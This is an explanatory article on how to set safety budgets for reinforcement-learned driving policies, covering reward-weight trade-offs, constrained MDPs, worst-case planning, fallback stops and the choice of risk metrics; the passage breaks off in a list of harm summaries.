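# Choosing a safety budget for a learned driving policy

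## Why a reward weight does not fix how much risk a car takes

A learned driving policy is a rule that turns what a self-driving car perceives into its next manoeuvre. A computer works out the rule from data or simulated practice. Every such policy trades progress against the chance of harm. For example, a car behind a slow vehicle on a two-way road can wait, which is slow and safe, or overtake in the oncoming lane, which is fast and risky. Developers usually handle this trade-off by subtracting a penalty for collisions from the score that the policy is trained to raise. They can instead set a safety budget, which is an upper limit on risk, and look for the policy that drives best within it.

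### Reward, cost and the weight between them

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) simulated the overtaking scene in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*. The car meets slow vehicles in its own lane and oncoming traffic, and the simulator randomises how they all behave. At each step the policy can carry on, move left, move right, speed up or slow down. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries manoeuvres, receives a score and does more of whatever raised the score.

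The reward is a score that, in this scene, is proportional to speed. A second score, called the cost, measures harm or a stand-in for harm, which here is time spent in the oncoming lane. If a drive has H steps, each step in that lane adds 1/H to the cost, so the cost of a whole drive is roughly the fraction of it the car spent there.

Adding up either score over a drive gives a return:

$$G_r=\sum_t \gamma^t R_r(s_t,a_t), \qquad G_c=\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)$$

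Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the manoeuvre, and $R_r$ and $R_c$ are the reward and the cost of that step. The discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. Traffic varies, so the same policy produces different totals on different drives. Designers therefore compare policies $\pi$ by their average totals, the expected returns $\mathbb{E}[G_r^\pi]$ and $\mathbb{E}[G_c^\pi]$.

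Each possible policy can be plotted as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. A policy that always waits sits at the lower left, and one that overtakes at every chance sits towards the upper right. Many clumsy policies earn less reward than either. The trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front, consists of the policies for which no other policy has both more reward and less cost. A sensible designer wants a policy on that curve, but it is hard to specify which one.

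The usual method folds both scores into one:

$$J_w(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G_r^\pi]-w\,\mathbb{E}[G_c^\pi]$$

The reward weight $w$ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. The Farama-hosted documentation for the simulator used in the overtaking scene describes the common reward as a velocity term plus a collision term, but leaves open how to choose a reward that produces realistic driving.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting earns a reward of 20 and keeps the car out of the oncoming lane, while overtaking earns 25 and puts the car in that lane for 10% of the drive. After the penalty, overtaking scores $25 - 0.1w$ and waiting still scores 20, so the trained car overtakes if $w$ is below 50 and waits if it is above 50. A designer who would accept an average of 5% of driving time in the oncoming lane might like a policy that overtakes on half its drives, for an average reward of 22.5.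 No weight makes this policy the only best choice, because all three policies tie at 50, and at any other weight either always waiting or always overtaking scores higher.

If the vehicle in front goes slower, so that waiting earns only 15, the tipping point rises from 50 to 100. With a weight of 60, the car used to wait but now overtakes, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

In general, as Carrara and colleagues explain, all policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line in the plot, and the weight sets the line's slope. The best policy is where the line touches the trade-off curve. That point depends on the curve's shape, which varies with the traffic and is unknown before training, so a car company that picks the weight cannot control where on the line its best policy lands.

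The training setup also affects how a policy drives. *CaRL* (2025), a study of driving policies in the CARLA simulator, kept the same multi-part reward and quadrupled the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm uses for each adjustment. Performance dropped sharply because training got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Collisions are only part of the performance measured, but the result shows that a reward function alone does not determine how the trained policy drives.

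Changing the weight still changes how the cars drive, and in the expected direction. In a racing game, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) starts from a default reward that weights overtaking and collisions at 0.5 each. A reward learned to match a preference for aggressive driving had a collision weight near zero and an overtaking weight of 2.7, and the cars became markedly more aggressive. A reward learned for timid driving had a collision weight of 2.4, and the cars held back. But a collision weight of 2.4 does not specify a crash rate.

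### Varying the penalty at one intersection

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, tried a range of reward weights on a single manoeuvre. Their simulated car had to turn left at an intersection without signals, with another car and a pedestrian in the way. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal. They varied the collision penalty from −1 to −5 and the penalty on every action, which encourages the car to finish quickly, from 0 to −0.05.

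The resulting policies lay along a curve of collision rate against crossing time. A larger collision penalty made the car more cautious, and a larger penalty per action made it faster and riskier. A collision penalty of −1.5 produced the safest policy that was still usable, meaning that it crossed no more slowly on average than a car choosing at random among safe actions. At −5 the car stayed at its starting position. The car becomes unusable somewhere between −1.5 and −5, but a designer cannot tell where from the reward function.

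Over 10,000 simulated runs, the ordinary learned policy collided in 0.2% of runs when it faced one car, 0.63% when it faced one pedestrian and 0.96% when it faced both. The rates differ almost fivefold, although the reward had the same form throughout (points for arriving, a penalty for colliding and a smaller one for each action). Designers who work this way train first, measure collisions and crossing times, and then pick the policy they prefer. Bouton and colleagues point out that covering every situation that might cause unsafe behaviour takes an enormous number of simulations.

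They also trained a policy that could choose only among actions with a probability of at least 0.9999 of reaching the goal without a collision. With both the car and the pedestrian present, it had no collisions in 10,000 runs and took about 28 steps to cross, against 22 for the ordinary policy. None of the reward weights they tried achieved that combination of safety and speed. The 0.9999 probability does not carry over to a real street, because it depends on a model of how other road users behave and was tested at only one simulated intersection. Still, the requirement specifies how likely a collision-free crossing must be, which a reward weight of −1.5 does not.

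### The risk that older reward functions accepted

Few teams publish such a range of results, but anyone with a finished reward function can calculate how much crashing it would allow, without any training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for reward functions that other researchers had published between 2017 and 2020. They collected 19 papers and studied ten in detail, in most cases writing to the researchers for missing information. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten.

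For each reward function, they estimated the return of three drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, one in which the car stays parked, and one that arrives safely. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the outcome would rather leave a car parked than send it into a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

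| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
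| Town driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything. For the crowd, the appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which is a slip: its own formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the results it goes on to state.)

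The seven reward functions go wrong in different ways. CARLA's original reward, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The reward with the separate motion planner has a collision penalty of 50, but its penalty for standing still is so large that six minutes of parking scores thousands of points worse than a crash. The racing game's reward has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

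That leaves two reward functions that put parking above crashing, and for these the interesting quantity is the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Let $p$ be the share of trips that arrive safely, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. The two options tie when

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

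For every crash there are then $p/(1-p)$ completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, which converts into a distance:

$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{length of a trip in km}$$

In Knox and colleagues' worked example, a crash scores −10, parking −5 and a safe arrival 10. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when the probability of a safe arrival, $p$, is 0.25, or one safe trip for every three crashes. With trips of 1 km, that is 0.83 km per collision. Any policy that does even slightly better than this outscores parking.

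The intersection reward has its indifference point at $p$ = 0.83, or one collision every 0.11 km on a 20-metre path. For the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, the indifference point is $p$ = 0.96, or one collision every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. They multiplied the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more raises the risk. Even under the crowd reward, a policy can crash about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers before it reaches the indifference point.

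The comparison is rough. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, and the simulated tasks pack an intersection or a crowd into a few dozen metres. The returns rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the original papers used in training. Still, the gap is a factor of 2,000, so the conclusion can tolerate large errors. A more important limit is that the audit covers how much risk a reward function permits, and a trained car may be far safer than that. In all nine cases a safe arrival scores highest, so a policy that can arrive safely without losing time will do so. The leniency matters when driving safely takes longer, as it does behind the slow vehicle on the two-way road.

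Knox and colleagues consider a practical reason why competent researchers might set penalties this low. Early in training the car drives badly, so under a harsh penalty the algorithm correctly learns that staying parked earns more reward than driving. Once the car stops moving, it gathers no experience from which to improve. This may be why the car trained with a penalty of −5 never left its starting position.

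Knox and colleagues propose separating the true reward function from the method of training. The reward function should reflect the risk tolerance that people want on real roads, regardless of the current policy's skill. Training can begin from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the collision weight can start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves, which leaves the final goal unchanged. They made this proposal in 2021 and left its demonstration to future work. Later methods adjust the weight automatically during training, but they need a limit to aim at. The proposal also implies that the penalty needed to discourage crashes without making the car stop driving depends on how well the car drives at the time.

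Designers seem to have chosen their weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a car, looked at the result, changed the reward and trained again until they were satisfied. A weight chosen this way suits the algorithm and training time the team used, but its effect under other conditions is unknown.

### Reward functions since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the indifference-point audit on the reward functions of 2025 and 2026. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an established way to validate a driving reward and found only the manual checks from 2021. Most of the reward functions they reviewed simply add up their terms. Where the terms are weighted, designers often tune the weights by hand, and the best values can change with the context or the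 manoeuvre. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, still complained that reward design gets too little attention and that designers have long treated safety as only a penalty for collisions.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts reward terms by type and frequency, with collision penalties among the most common. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software that searches a model of the car and its reward for violations of stated rules, such as the rule that no reward may rise once a situation has become unsafe. This can expose a faulty reward before training starts, but it does not show whether the reward tolerates a crash per kilometre or a crash per million kilometres.

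For a few recent reward functions, the published numbers allow a rough calculation of how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes off 0.75 for a collision, after which the drive continues. A car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, and a parked car scores 0, so driving and parking tie at four collisions for every three arrivals. This leniency is less alarming because the agents are simulated road users and will never steer a real car. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes off 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those final scores, and parking as 0, driving and parking tie at five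 vehicle crashes for every two arrivals, or five pedestrians or cyclists hit for every three arrivals. These calculations cover only the reward, and a separate safety mechanism could hold the trained car to a far stricter standard.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch with a collision gets −5, and otherwise the car collects reward mainly for progress, so within one stretch a crash scores lower than standing safely still. Over a whole drive, the comparison would depend on how much reward the car had already collected for progress. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) replaces the single weight with a collision weight drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver, which the policy receives as an input. The purpose is to fill the simulation with drivers of different temperaments. With a weight of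 1, a collision at 10 metres per second cancels eight waypoint rewards, and with a weight of 0 it cancels none. This produces varied drivers, but someone who set the input to 0.7 would still have to run the simulation and count the crashes to find out how much risk the car takes.

A regulator or a passenger would start with a limit, such as a tolerable number of collisions per million kilometres or a maximum share of the drive spent in the oncoming lane. The weighted sum doesn't include such a limit, so people can choose a weight without deciding how much risk the car may take. A safety budget requires someone to make that decision and state it in units that an outsider can check.

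## Choosing the goal: maximal safety, minimal risk or a limit on risk

Before a company can put a number on acceptable risk, it has to decide what the car should aim for. The goals "maximal safety" and "minimal risk" can each mean several things, and most of these, taken literally, would keep the car parked.

To distinguish these meanings, suppose a company has four policies for the two-way road with the slow vehicle and knows exactly how each one performs. The reward is an average per trip, and "parked" means stopped off the road.

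| Policy | Reward | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Wait behind the slow vehicle | 60 | 1 |
| Overtake only in long gaps | 64 | 4 |
| Overtake readily | 80 | 10 |

### Safety as a score and risk as a cost

The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, by Leurent, Maillard and Efimov, start with two scores to maximize, one for completing the task and one for safety. Under the heading "From maximal safety to minimal risk", they flip the sign of the safety score, which turns it into a risk to minimize. This only mirrors the trade-off curve. In the example, the company could relabel the crash counts as 0, −1, −4 and −10 safety points, and choosing between the four policies would be just as hard.

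A cost is more practical than a safety score, which can use any scale. Adding 100 to every policy's score doesn't change the ranking, so a score of 96 means little by itself. A crash count has a zero, which means no crashes, and a unit that lets a regulator compare the policy with other cars. It is then natural to mark a value β on the risk axis and look for the policy with the highest task completion below it, as the slides do next. A minimum safety score would also work, provided that the score still counted crashes.

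Minimising crashes and maximising safety are the same goal, and it can't be the only one, because the policy that best meets it leaves the car parked. Ranking policies by safety first and using reward only to break ties gives the same result, because only the parked car has zero crashes. Leurent's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2020), concludes that a car among other drivers cannot be absolutely safe, or can be so only by giving up its usefulness.

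Penalizing crashes in the reward can get the car moving, but no penalty weight leads to the long-gap policy. If each crash per million trips cancels $w$ points of reward, the parked car scores $0$, waiting scores $60-w$, the long-gap policy scores $64-4w$ and overtaking readily scores $80-10w$. The parked car scores highest when $w$ is above 60, waiting when $w$ is between 2.22 and 60, and overtaking readily when $w$ is below 2.22. Raising the weight from 3 to 50 therefore doesn't change the policy. The long-gap policy never scores highest because it beats waiting only when $w$ is below 1.33 and beats overtaking readily only when $w$ is above 2.67. At a weight of about 2.22, waiting and overtaking readily tie, although overtaking readily causes ten times as many crashes.

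### The most reward within a budget

The alternative is to keep the two scores apart and put the limit into the problem itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[G_r^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[G_c^\pi]\le\beta$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most β. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which extends the ordinary problem of learning to drive with a cost for every step and a safety budget β that the designer fixes before training. Leurent's thesis lists as one application the work of Bouton and colleagues, who required a 0.9999 probability of a safe crossing.

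The example fits the formula if the cost is 1 when a crash happens and 0 at every other step, a crash ends the trip, and the discount γ is 1. The expected cost of a trip is then the probability that it ends in a crash, and a budget of 4 crashes per million trips means β = 0.000004. With γ below 1, a crash late in the trip would count for less than a crash at the first junction, which is hard to justify when the aim is to limit crashes.

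A budget of 4 rules out the policy of overtaking readily. Of the three policies that remain, the long-gap policy earns the most, so this budget selects the one policy that no weight could select. Budgets of 0, 1 and 10 result in parking, waiting and overtaking readily, respectively.

The formula does not distinguish between two policies that both keep within the budget and earn the same reward. Leurent and colleagues therefore rank the aims: respect the budget, then maximise the reward, then minimise the cost among the remaining policies. Without the last step, a car on an empty road might take risks that earn it no extra reward.

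A more serious objection is that a budget also ignores whether the extra reward is worth the extra risk. Moving from waiting to overtaking in long gaps raises crashes from 1 to 4 per million trips and the reward from 60 to 64. Anyone who values avoiding one crash per million trips at more than 1.33 points would reject that trade, but a car with a budget of 4 would overtake even if the gain were only 0.1 points. A designer who doesn't want the car to use up its budget for such small gains can set a lower budget, or combine the limit with a modest penalty for crashes.

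### Whether the car may mix two policies

The long-gap policy is best only if the car has to use the same policy on every trip. Suppose instead that the car chooses between the other two policies at random before each trip, overtaking readily with probability $\tfrac13$ and waiting otherwise. The crash rate averages $\tfrac13\times10+\tfrac23\times1=4$ per million trips, which is exactly the budget. The reward averages $\tfrac13\times80+\tfrac23\times60\approx66.7$, compared with 64 for the long-gap policy. Once the company allows mixing, the long-gap policy is no longer on the trade-off curve, which is why no weight could select it.

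Mixtures like this are the normal solution to a constrained problem. Leurent's proof about a single decision under a budget relies on a 1985 theorem by Beutler and Ross that the solutions are mixtures of two deterministic policies. A company that writes down a CMDP and doesn't forbid mixing should expect to get a mixture. A training method that automatically adjusts the weight on cost can produce much the same result, with the weight hovering around 2.22.

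Is that acceptable? Across the whole fleet, the company expects four crashes per million trips either way, and passengers arrive sooner on average. But five out of six of those crashes happen on the third of trips that the car drives aggressively. The passengers on those trips, and the oncoming drivers they meet, run ten times the risk of people on the other trips.

If the company chooses a policy at random for each trip, every passenger faces the same risk beforehand, 4 in a million. If it permanently gives the aggressive policy to a third of its cars, or uses it in a third of the city, some people face a risk of 10 in a million every day, which the average doesn't show.

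Even if the draw is fair, the company would find a crash awkward to explain. Investigators who ask why the mixed car pulled out into a short gap would learn that a random number decided it, and that the car might refuse the same gap on its next trip. Luck also decides which of the long-gap car's trips end in a crash, but that car applies one standard to every gap, and the company can explain that standard or change it.

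A reasonable test is whether the company would defend overtaking readily as its policy on every trip. If 10 crashes per million trips is indefensible, careful driving on other trips doesn't justify that rate. A company that takes this view can apply the limit to each policy the car might draw, as well as to the average. The long-gap policy is then the best choice again, though reward falls by 2.7 points.

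### Planning for the worst case

Maximal safety can also mean making the worst outcome as good as possible. Leurent's thesis shows how this differs from maximising average reward, using a car at a roundabout. Waiting earns 0. Merging earns 1, except that with a small probability δ the car crashes and loses $(1-\delta)/\delta$. If δ is one in a million, the loss is 999,999. Leurent chose these numbers so that merging also averages 0. A car that maximises average reward therefore has no preference between the two, while a car that makes its worst outcome as good as possible waits.

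A car that looks only at the worst outcome waits. With the same penalty, it would still wait if the chance of a crash were one in a billion, because probability plays no part in its choice. Applied literally to the four policies, this rule picks the parked car yet again, since any of the others can end in a crash.

Working versions of the idea therefore restrict which cases count. Leurent writes the goal as

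$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of models of how the traffic might behave. For each policy, the planner works out the average return under every model in the set and keeps the lowest. A behaviour that appears in none of the models has no effect on the result.

Chapter 7 of the thesis presents such a planner. It observes the other cars and estimates the parameters that describe how each one drives. For these parameters it keeps a region of values that contains the truth with a stated probability, whereas a conventional planner would keep only the best guess. It uses that region to compute the range of positions each car could reach, then scores every candidate sequence of manoeuvres by the worst result within those ranges. The other cars' destinations are also unknown, so it repeats the calculation for each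 route they might take and again keeps the lowest score.

The motive is that a planner working from a single best guess will pass very close to other vehicles if it optimises for speed and only has to avoid predicted collisions. In the thesis's illustration of a car merging into a roundabout, a prediction error of less than half a metre is enough to cause a crash.

Leurent compared several planners, and a policy learned without any model, at a simulated intersection:

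| Planner or policy | Runs with a collision | Lowest return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how the other cars really behave | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Best guess, but told the other cars' true routes | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Best guess, and has to guess the routes too | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Worst case over driving styles and routes | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Learned policy without a model | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

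Caution reduced the return very little here. The worst-case planner, which had to guess the routes, averaged 7.1, while a planner that knew them averaged 7.3. The fairer comparison is with the other planner that had to guess, and the worst-case planner had fewer collisions and a higher return than that one. Crashes also reduce the return, so avoiding them makes up for some of the return lost to caution. The learned policy had caused about 1,060 simulated collisions in its 3,000 training runs.

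In a companion test, Leurent ran 100 simulations of a vehicle steering around obstacles under unknown friction. The worst-case planner had no collisions, and the best-guess planner collided in 4% of runs. No collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 per million. The mathematical guarantee is stronger than the test result, but it holds only if the other cars behave according to one of the planner's models. The planner can discard models that contradict what it observes, but it cannot add new ones.

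Enlarging the set of models doesn't solve this. Leurent shows an ordinary highway scene in which the car would be in danger if its neighbours behaved like adversaries, and says that a car that avoided all such situations would be unacceptably cautious. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. The designer therefore has to leave some behaviours out, and choosing how unlikely a sudden swerve must be before the planner may ignore it means choosing how much risk to accept. This is similar to choosing β, but an outsider will find the choice much harder to interpret because it is part of a traffic model's assumptions and isn't expressed as a crash rate.

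Some researchers have tried weaker standards. One described in the thesis, passive motion safety, only requires the robot to be motionless whenever a collision could occur, so a stationary car counts as safe even if a lorry is about to run into it. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough room to stop.

### The minimal risk condition and harm from stopping

"Minimal risk" has another meaning in vehicle standards. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car falls back to when it cannot continue safely. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical behaviours as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. The car reaches this state without comparing every alternative to find the one with the least risk.

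Stopping often makes sense, for instance when bad weather blinds a sensor. But it reduces risk only if surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Tandon and colleagues collected 11 public reports of automated vehicles causing trouble, most of them by stopping. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Tandon and colleagues describe the collection as a small sample from inconsistent reporting, so it shows that these problems can happen but not how often.

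The best-documented recent case occurred in Austin on March 1, 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi on its way to a passenger blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. A bystander filmed it. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that the ambulance service confirmed the interference and said a police officer had quickly moved the car, and that the man waiting for the ride estimated the delay at a couple of minutes. Waymo said in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the ambulance service said that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. These statements date from the days after the shooting, and an investigation might add to them.

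In an earlier case, a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, delayed an ambulance carrying a man whom a bus had hit, and the man later died. Investigators found the automated car not at fault, according to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*, a secondary account. Neither case shows that a stopped robotaxi caused a death, though in both the car stood where it could have caused one.

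Stopping on a fast road is more directly dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways in October 2025, one in Arizona and one in Florida. Another vehicle ran into each stationary car, and both crashes were fatal. The website Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports which suggest that a driver-assistance system had been active within 30 seconds of impact. That doesn't establish why the cars stopped, and a human driver is supposed to supervise such a system. The crashes are evidence about the danger of a stationary car in a live lane, but only weak evidence about automated fallbacks.

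In a well-known case of a different kind, a robotaxi pinned a pedestrian under a tyre. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop in their text but record in their table that the car dragged her. Legal Reader likewise reports that a human driver had thrown the woman into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, failed to detect her underneath and dragged her for 20 feet. On that account, the worst error was moving again. A rule that always favoured stopping would go wrong in at least one of these cases, as would a rule that always favoured clearing the road.

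Regulators have begun to treat obstruction as a safety matter. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that the US road-safety regulator had identified a "pattern" of such interference and was demanding a solution from manufacturers. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that new Texas rules require licences and emergency response plans.

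### What the cost has to count

A safety budget limits only the harms counted toward it. If it counts only collisions in which the car drives into something, stopping in a live lane uses none of the budget, so training can favor stopping there whenever that increases reward. Suppose the waiting policy in the example also stops in its lane whenever it is unsure, causing drivers behind it to crash four more times per million trips. The policy's true count rises from 1 to 5, which exceeds a budget of 4, but a company that counted only collisions in which its own car drove into something would still record 1.

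The cost should therefore include crashes that the car makes more likely, whoever is legally at fault. This is harder than counting the car's own collisions, because other drivers would sometimes crash anyway and only the increase should count. A simulator can estimate the increase by running the same traffic with and without the manoeuvre, if its drivers react as real ones do. The cost also has to cover people outside the vehicle, some of whom are much easier to injure. Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving agent with a cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, aiming particularly to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

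A passenger's late arrival already lowers the reward, so adding the same delay to the cost would count it twice. But when the car blocks an ambulance, the delay can harm a patient whom neither the reward nor the cost includes. The average harm is hard to estimate from a handful of cases, because most blockages probably do no lasting damage and a few could be fatal.

A company could avoid the estimate by setting a second limit, for example on the minutes its cars spend blocking emergency vehicles per million trips. A CMDP can include several costs, each with its own budget. Leurent's thesis cites a car-racing simulation in which the policy had to meet one limit on braking and another on the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

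Counting these harms also changes what minimal risk means in the middle of a trip. A car with a failing sensor in a fast lane may face less total risk if it drives slowly to the next exit than if it stops where it is. Every option carries some risk, so a budget of zero would permit no action, and the designer has to set the budget above zero even for the fallback.

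## Defining the risk that the budget limits

A budget of 4 crashes per million trips counts a scraped bumper and a cyclist's death equally. It also allows the same crash risk for a trip across town as for a trip across the country, and it doesn't specify who gets hurt. Before choosing a number, a company has to decide which events to count, how much driving the limit covers, how to combine many possible harms into one figure, and whose harm to include.

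### Collisions, injuries, near misses and broken rules

People care most about deaths and serious injuries, but these are too rare to guide decisions. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives death rates of about one per 74 million miles in the US and one per 192 million in the UK. A fleet that matched the US rate would average 0.04 deaths over 3 million miles, so having no deaths over that distance would be almost no evidence that it had stayed within a limit on deaths.

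Collisions of any kind happen far more often than deaths, so a company that limits collisions learns sooner whether it is within its limit. But Koopman and Widen point out that it is unclear how accurately minor crashes predict deaths. A defective software update could cause several severe crashes at once in a fleet that had previously had only minor ones. A plain count also treats a slow bump and a fast one as equally bad. Weighting collisions by severity fixes this, but someone then has to decide how many minor injuries equal a death, and the collisions with the most weight are again the rarest.

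Near misses are more frequent still. *Risk Management Core* (2023) gives an example in which a van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks each year, and one in 3,000 is a fatal collision. A fleet of 100 vans would then have 300 near misses a year and one death every ten years. The company can count near misses within weeks, but it has to assume how many are fatal, and training can change that proportion. If a learned policy halves the near misses but passes pedestrians faster, so that one in 1,000 is fatal, deaths rise by half. The count can also omit dangerous passes. If a near miss means passing within a metre, a van can pass at 1.1 metres at any speed without adding to the count.

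Broken rules are often easy to detect, so they can stand in for risk. The overtaking simulation, for example, uses time spent in the oncoming lane as its cost. But obeying a rule is sometimes more dangerous than breaking it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Either keeping to the limit or matching the traffic may raise the risk of an accident. Rules can also contradict each other. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car in a partly blocked lane that must yield to an ambulance, stay behind a double yellow line and keep its distance from every obstacle. If no manoeuvre satisfies all three rules, a planner that treats them as absolute finds no solution and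 stops, possibly in front of the ambulance.

Rule-breaking may still deserve its own limit. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They doubt society would accept this.

A designer can also count predicted risk against the budget instead of waiting for events. Li and Okhrin do this by combining collision probability and severity, so a risky gap counts even when nobody gets hurt. The policy can then learn from ordinary drives, but the risk estimate is only as good as the forecast. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin add random noise to the paths that people actually followed in the recorded data, information that a car on a real street doesn't have. An outsider can count injuries without trusting a forecast, so it makes sense to state the budget in injuries, train on something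 more frequent, and recheck the conversion between the two whenever the policy changes.

### Per decision, per trip or per mile

The left-turning car described earlier could choose only actions with at least a 0.9999 probability of a collision-free crossing. This allows up to one collision in 10,000 crossings, or about one in 500 trips if each trip has 20 such intersections. The risk adds up even faster when the limit applies to each decision. A car that makes one decision per second makes 1,200 on a 20-minute trip, so a limit of one in a million per decision allows up to about 1,200 crashes per million trips.

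To keep to 4 crashes per million trips, the company could limit the risk of each decision to 1 in 300 million. Most of the allowed risk would then go unused on empty roads, and the limit may be too strict for a left turn across traffic. A budget for the whole trip lets the policy take risks where they save the most time.

A budget per trip gives a one-mile ride the same allowance as a hundred-mile ride, so a company could improve its figures by serving more short trips. A limit per mile avoids this, but the risk per mile depends on the road. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so adding highway miles could hide a drop in safety on city streets. Under a limit per hour, time stuck in traffic adds to the allowance even though the car is unlikely to hurt anyone then. If trips average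 10 miles, 4 crashes per million trips equals one crash per 2.5 million miles, but this conversion holds only while the mix of trips and roads stays the same.

Discounting can weaken a trip budget without anyone noticing. Li and Okhrin, like many researchers who use CMDPs, limit a discounted sum of costs. Suppose the discount γ is 0.99 per second and the car runs the same small crash risk $p$ in every second of a 20-minute trip. The true risk is about $1{,}200p$, but the discounted cost is

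$$\sum_{t=0}^{1199}0.99^t\,p\approx100p$$

A discounted budget of 4 crashes per million trips would then permit about 48 actual crashes. A crash five minutes into the trip counts as a twentieth of a crash, so the policy can lower its discounted crash count by postponing risky manoeuvres. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, but a trip does end, so the designer can discount the reward and leave the crash count undiscounted. If the training method requires a discount, the company should count crashes over complete trips before it claims to have met the budget.

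### How to summarise a spread of harms

Let $Z$ be the harm on one trip and α a small fraction, such as 1 in 10,000. Designers can summarise the possible values of $Z$ in several ways:

- The mean, $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. This is what the budget in a CMDP normally limits.
- A chance limit requires $P[Z>0]\le\alpha$, so the probability of any harm may not exceed α.
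- Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level of harm that a trip exceeds with a probability of at most α: $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z: P[Z>z]\le\alpha\}$.
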